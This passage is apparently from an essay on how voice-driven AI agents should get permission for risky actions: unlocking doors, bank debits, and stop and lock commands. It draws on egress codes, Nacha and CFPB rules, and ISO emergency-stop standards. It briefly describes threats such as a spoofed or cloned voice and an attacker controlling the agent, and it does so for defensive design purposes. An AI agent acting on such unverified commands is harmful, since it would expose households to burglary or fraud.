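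A cap also has to allow for normal spending. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, which gives guidance on debits that vary, suggests basing the range for a gas bill on the highest winter bill and the lowest summer one. With a cap below €90, a household that spends €90 on its weekly shop would have to approve that order separately or choose a higher cap. It can offset the risk of a higher cap by discovering unauthorized spending sooner. If the cap is €100 a day and discovery takes one day, the household can lose at most €100.

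None of this works for a front door, because even a limit of one unlocking a day would let a burglar in.

### People who can't use a screen or a key

A lock that requires a tap and a fingerprint excludes some of the people who benefit most from voice control. Someone with severe muscle weakness may speak clearly but be unable to hold a phone against a door. If the lock doesn't accept her voice, she has to wait for somebody else to let in her carer. A blind customer similarly struggles with a payment screen her phone doesn't read aloud.

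The strict rule requires permission from something other than the words, which a resident can give without using her fingers or eyesight. Ordinary software could read out a fixed sentence taken from the actual command, such as "Unlock the front door now?", and she could answer with a switch operated by her head, foot or breath. If she can only use speech, the software could play a random word into her earphone and open the door only after she repeats it. A stranger on the step can't hear the word, and it works only once, so learning it later wouldn't help him. If he made the request himself, she would hear the question and stay silent.

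She may not need a second device for this. In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, approval on a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own machine. This is encouraging for somebody who can manage only one device, but the people in those experiments were simulated, and a confirmation on the same machine fails if an attacker controls that machine. Standing permissions can also help. Her carer's key could work from eight to nine on weekday mornings without anyone having to say anything.

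These alternatives leave some people out. The earphone is one more thing to wear and charge, and is no use to someone who can't hear the word or repeat it clearly enough for the software. A full description of a payment takes longer to hear than to read and is harder to check again. A relative or carer may have to set up the permissions, which gives that person control over who enters the resident's home.

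If nothing else works, unlocking by voice alone may be her best option, since being unable to open the door is dangerous too. The strict rule allows this if she enables it beforehand. But she would face more risk than other customers because the manufacturer had not built a control she could use, and manufacturers should treat that as a defect.

### Fires, falls and a neighbour at the door

In a fire, nobody should have to convince a computer to let them out. US workplace safety rules already prevent this. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* requires that employees be able to open exit doors from the inside "without keys, tools, or special knowledge", and it prohibits any device on those doors that would hinder escape if it failed.

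The International Building Code's *Means of Egress* (2021), part of a model code for US buildings, describes how electric locks can meet such a requirement. In one arrangement, a sensor unlocks the door as somebody approaches from inside. A button marked "PUSH TO EXIT" must also cut the lock's power directly, "independent of other electronics", for at least 30 seconds. A power failure or the fire alarm also releases the lock. Some buildings may delay an exit to deter theft, but it must take no more than three seconds of pushing on the door to start an irreversible countdown. The door then opens within 15 seconds, or 30 with official approval.

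An AI agent has no part in any of these steps. The strict rule for doors therefore applies only to people coming in. The IBC Commentary's *Normal Locking Arrangements* (2021) likewise allows the outside of a door to require a card, fob or code as long as people inside can leave without one. A magnetic lock that releases for a fire alarm also lets in whoever set off the alarm, but the code allows this risk so that people are not trapped.

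This reply helps only those who can reach the door. Suppose an elderly woman has fallen in her kitchen and a neighbour shouts through the letterbox that she needs help. He may be right, but a burglar could shout the same thing, and the lock can't tell them apart. Her household can prepare by giving the neighbour a key or arranging for a monitoring centre to issue a single-use pass. She should also be able to call that centre just by saying "help", because a false call does far less harm than unlocking the door by mistake.

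Under the strict rule, if she prepared nothing, she has to wait until somebody breaks in, and she could die before then. An 85-year-old who lives alone and has fallen before might reasonably fear that delay more than a burglar. She could let the centre's staff decide whether to open the door. She would still be relying on a stranger's judgement of what he hears, but he can have his own credential for the door, and a log can record his decision.

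### A recorded voice can authorize a bank debit

American payment rules conflict with the strict rule more directly. Nacha writes the rules for ACH, the network that carries US bank debits. According to Nacha's *Meaningful Modernization*, a consumer can authorize a debit orally through an assistant such as Alexa or Siri, as well as by telephone. The law firm DLA Piper (2021) repeats Nacha's example, "Voice Assistant, pay my bill". For a single payment, the company collecting the money must record the authorization or send written notice of it before the payment settles, and must keep that evidence for two years.

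Regular debits need a signed or "similarly authenticated" writing, but a recording of a phone call can qualify. The CFPB's *Requirements for Consumer Authorizations for Preauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* (2015) explains that an electronic signature can be an "electronic sound" if the person intends to sign with it. This bulletin isn't binding, but it was not among the 67 guidance documents withdrawn by the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

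For telemarketing, the eCFR's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2010) accepts recorded oral authorization if the recording shows that the customer received eight pieces of information. They include the goods, the amount, the payment dates and the account. (Payments by protected credit or debit cards are exempt.)

Much of this fits the strict rule. In the usual sequence in Nacha's *Voice Payments* (2022), a customer enrols with a company that bills her, authorizes future debits and adds the company's service to her smart speaker. She can pay by voice only after these steps. If the speaker picks up "pay my bill" from a television, the money goes to a company she already owes. But Nacha also lets her give the advance authorization orally, and then her words add to what the company may take from her account, which the strict rule forbids.

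The rules that let people authorize bank debits by voice depend on correcting mistakes afterwards, which isn't possible with a burglary. Consumers generally have 60 days from the relevant bank statement to report an error. According to Nacha (2025), a debit without proper authorization can also lead to returns for up to two years, plus the first 95 days after the first faulty debit. A recording of the authorization is also weaker evidence than it seems. The CFPB says the process should show the consumer's identity as well as her assent, but a cloned voice produces a recording that appears to show both.

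The graded rule is therefore partly right. If a debit goes to a known company and someone else will refund it, spoken authorization can be good enough, even when it creates a new permission. The strict rule would add inconvenience in that case for a modest gain. But the refund depends on the customer noticing the debit, so people who rarely read their statements get less protection. Refunds also don't help with a transfer to a new recipient who empties the receiving account within the hour.

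### The cost of asking every time

A system that requires approval for everything may protect people less because of approval fatigue, and the approvals also take time. If a household's agent requested 20 approvals a day and each took 33 seconds, the median with the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, someone would spend 11 minutes a day on them, or about 67 hours a year.

The system should ask when the permission changes, not each time the agent uses it. European banks may already work this way. The European Commission's regulation requires strong authentication when a customer adds someone to her list of trusted payees, but not when she pays someone on the list. It also requires authentication to set up a series of equal payments to the same payee and to make the first payment, but not for the rest.

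*ActWithin* extends this to payments whose final amount isn't known yet. The payer signs a set of alternatives in advance, along with the complete payment histories she would accept. Suppose a builder's bill will be either €800 or €950, depending on the materials. She could approve both amounts on the condition that only one is paid. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and can choose, reorder or repeat anything she has signed. He still can't forge her signature or change the records, so he can't collect both amounts.

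He can collect €950 when the correct bill was €800. The automatic checks can't determine which amount is right, so she could lose €150, or more with a wider range. People who are tired of prompts may well approve wide ranges. Software can help by showing the largest possible loss beside the range before she signs, which is easier to judge than a list of permitted payments.

### Who may say "stop" or "lock"?

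Stopping a machine usually leaves it with less power to do harm, so anyone nearby should be able to tell it to stop, including a child or a visitor with no account. This is consistent with the strict rule, because the manufacturer grants everyone this permission in advance. Similarly, under the CFPB's commentary, a US bank must honour an oral order to stop a scheduled debit if the customer gives it at least three business days ahead. But if she cancels the whole authorization, the bank can ask for written confirmation and may resume the debits if it gets none within 14 days.

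ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires an emergency stop to be available at all times and triggered by a single human action. The person pressing it should not have to weigh the consequences first. The stop overrides the machine's other functions, but it must not interfere with releasing trapped people or putting out a fire. The machine stays stopped until somebody deliberately resets the device, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

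The standard defines an emergency stop device as "manually actuated", so a spoken "stop" can add to the button but not replace it. Speech is also slower and less reliable than a button. The hospital cart described earlier brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If it is moving at 1.5 metres per second and the controller reacts to a button in 0.2 seconds, the cart travels about 0.86 metres before it stops. If speech recognition takes one second, it travels about 2.06 metres. In a noisy ward, the speech recognition system may not recognise the word at all.

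A false "stop" can also be dangerous. A driverless car that halts in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and a robot that cuts power to its arm may drop the patient it is lifting. ISO's standard requires that an emergency stop create no additional hazards. It allows a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately, or a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. The standard exempts machines for which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk.

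Designers of cars and care robots can borrow the idea of a controlled stop. When a passenger says "stop", the car should look for a safe place to pull over, as Waymo's does, and a lifting robot should hold or lower the patient. A few devices should not stop on the word alone. A ventilator keeps a patient alive, so "stop the ventilator" requires the same checks as any other dangerous command.

Anyone close enough to see a machine should be able to stop it without a credential, but remote stop commands should require one, because a single message over the internet could halt every cart in a hospital at once. A prankster nearby can still keep a delivery robot from moving by shouting at it all afternoon. The robot should keep obeying him because the next shout may be a real warning. Its operator can send someone to move it and check a log of the stops to see where they keep happening.

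A false "lock" is harmless only if people can still get out. Voice locking should be available only on doors with an inside handle that works without power, a phone or a key. Some older deadbolts need a key on both sides, and if speech from a television locked one of those, it could trap a family in a fire. Cars need a further safeguard, because a small child can't work the handle. Before a car locks on a spoken command, it should check for someone inside, and if it finds a child alone, it should sound the horn and alert the owner's phone.
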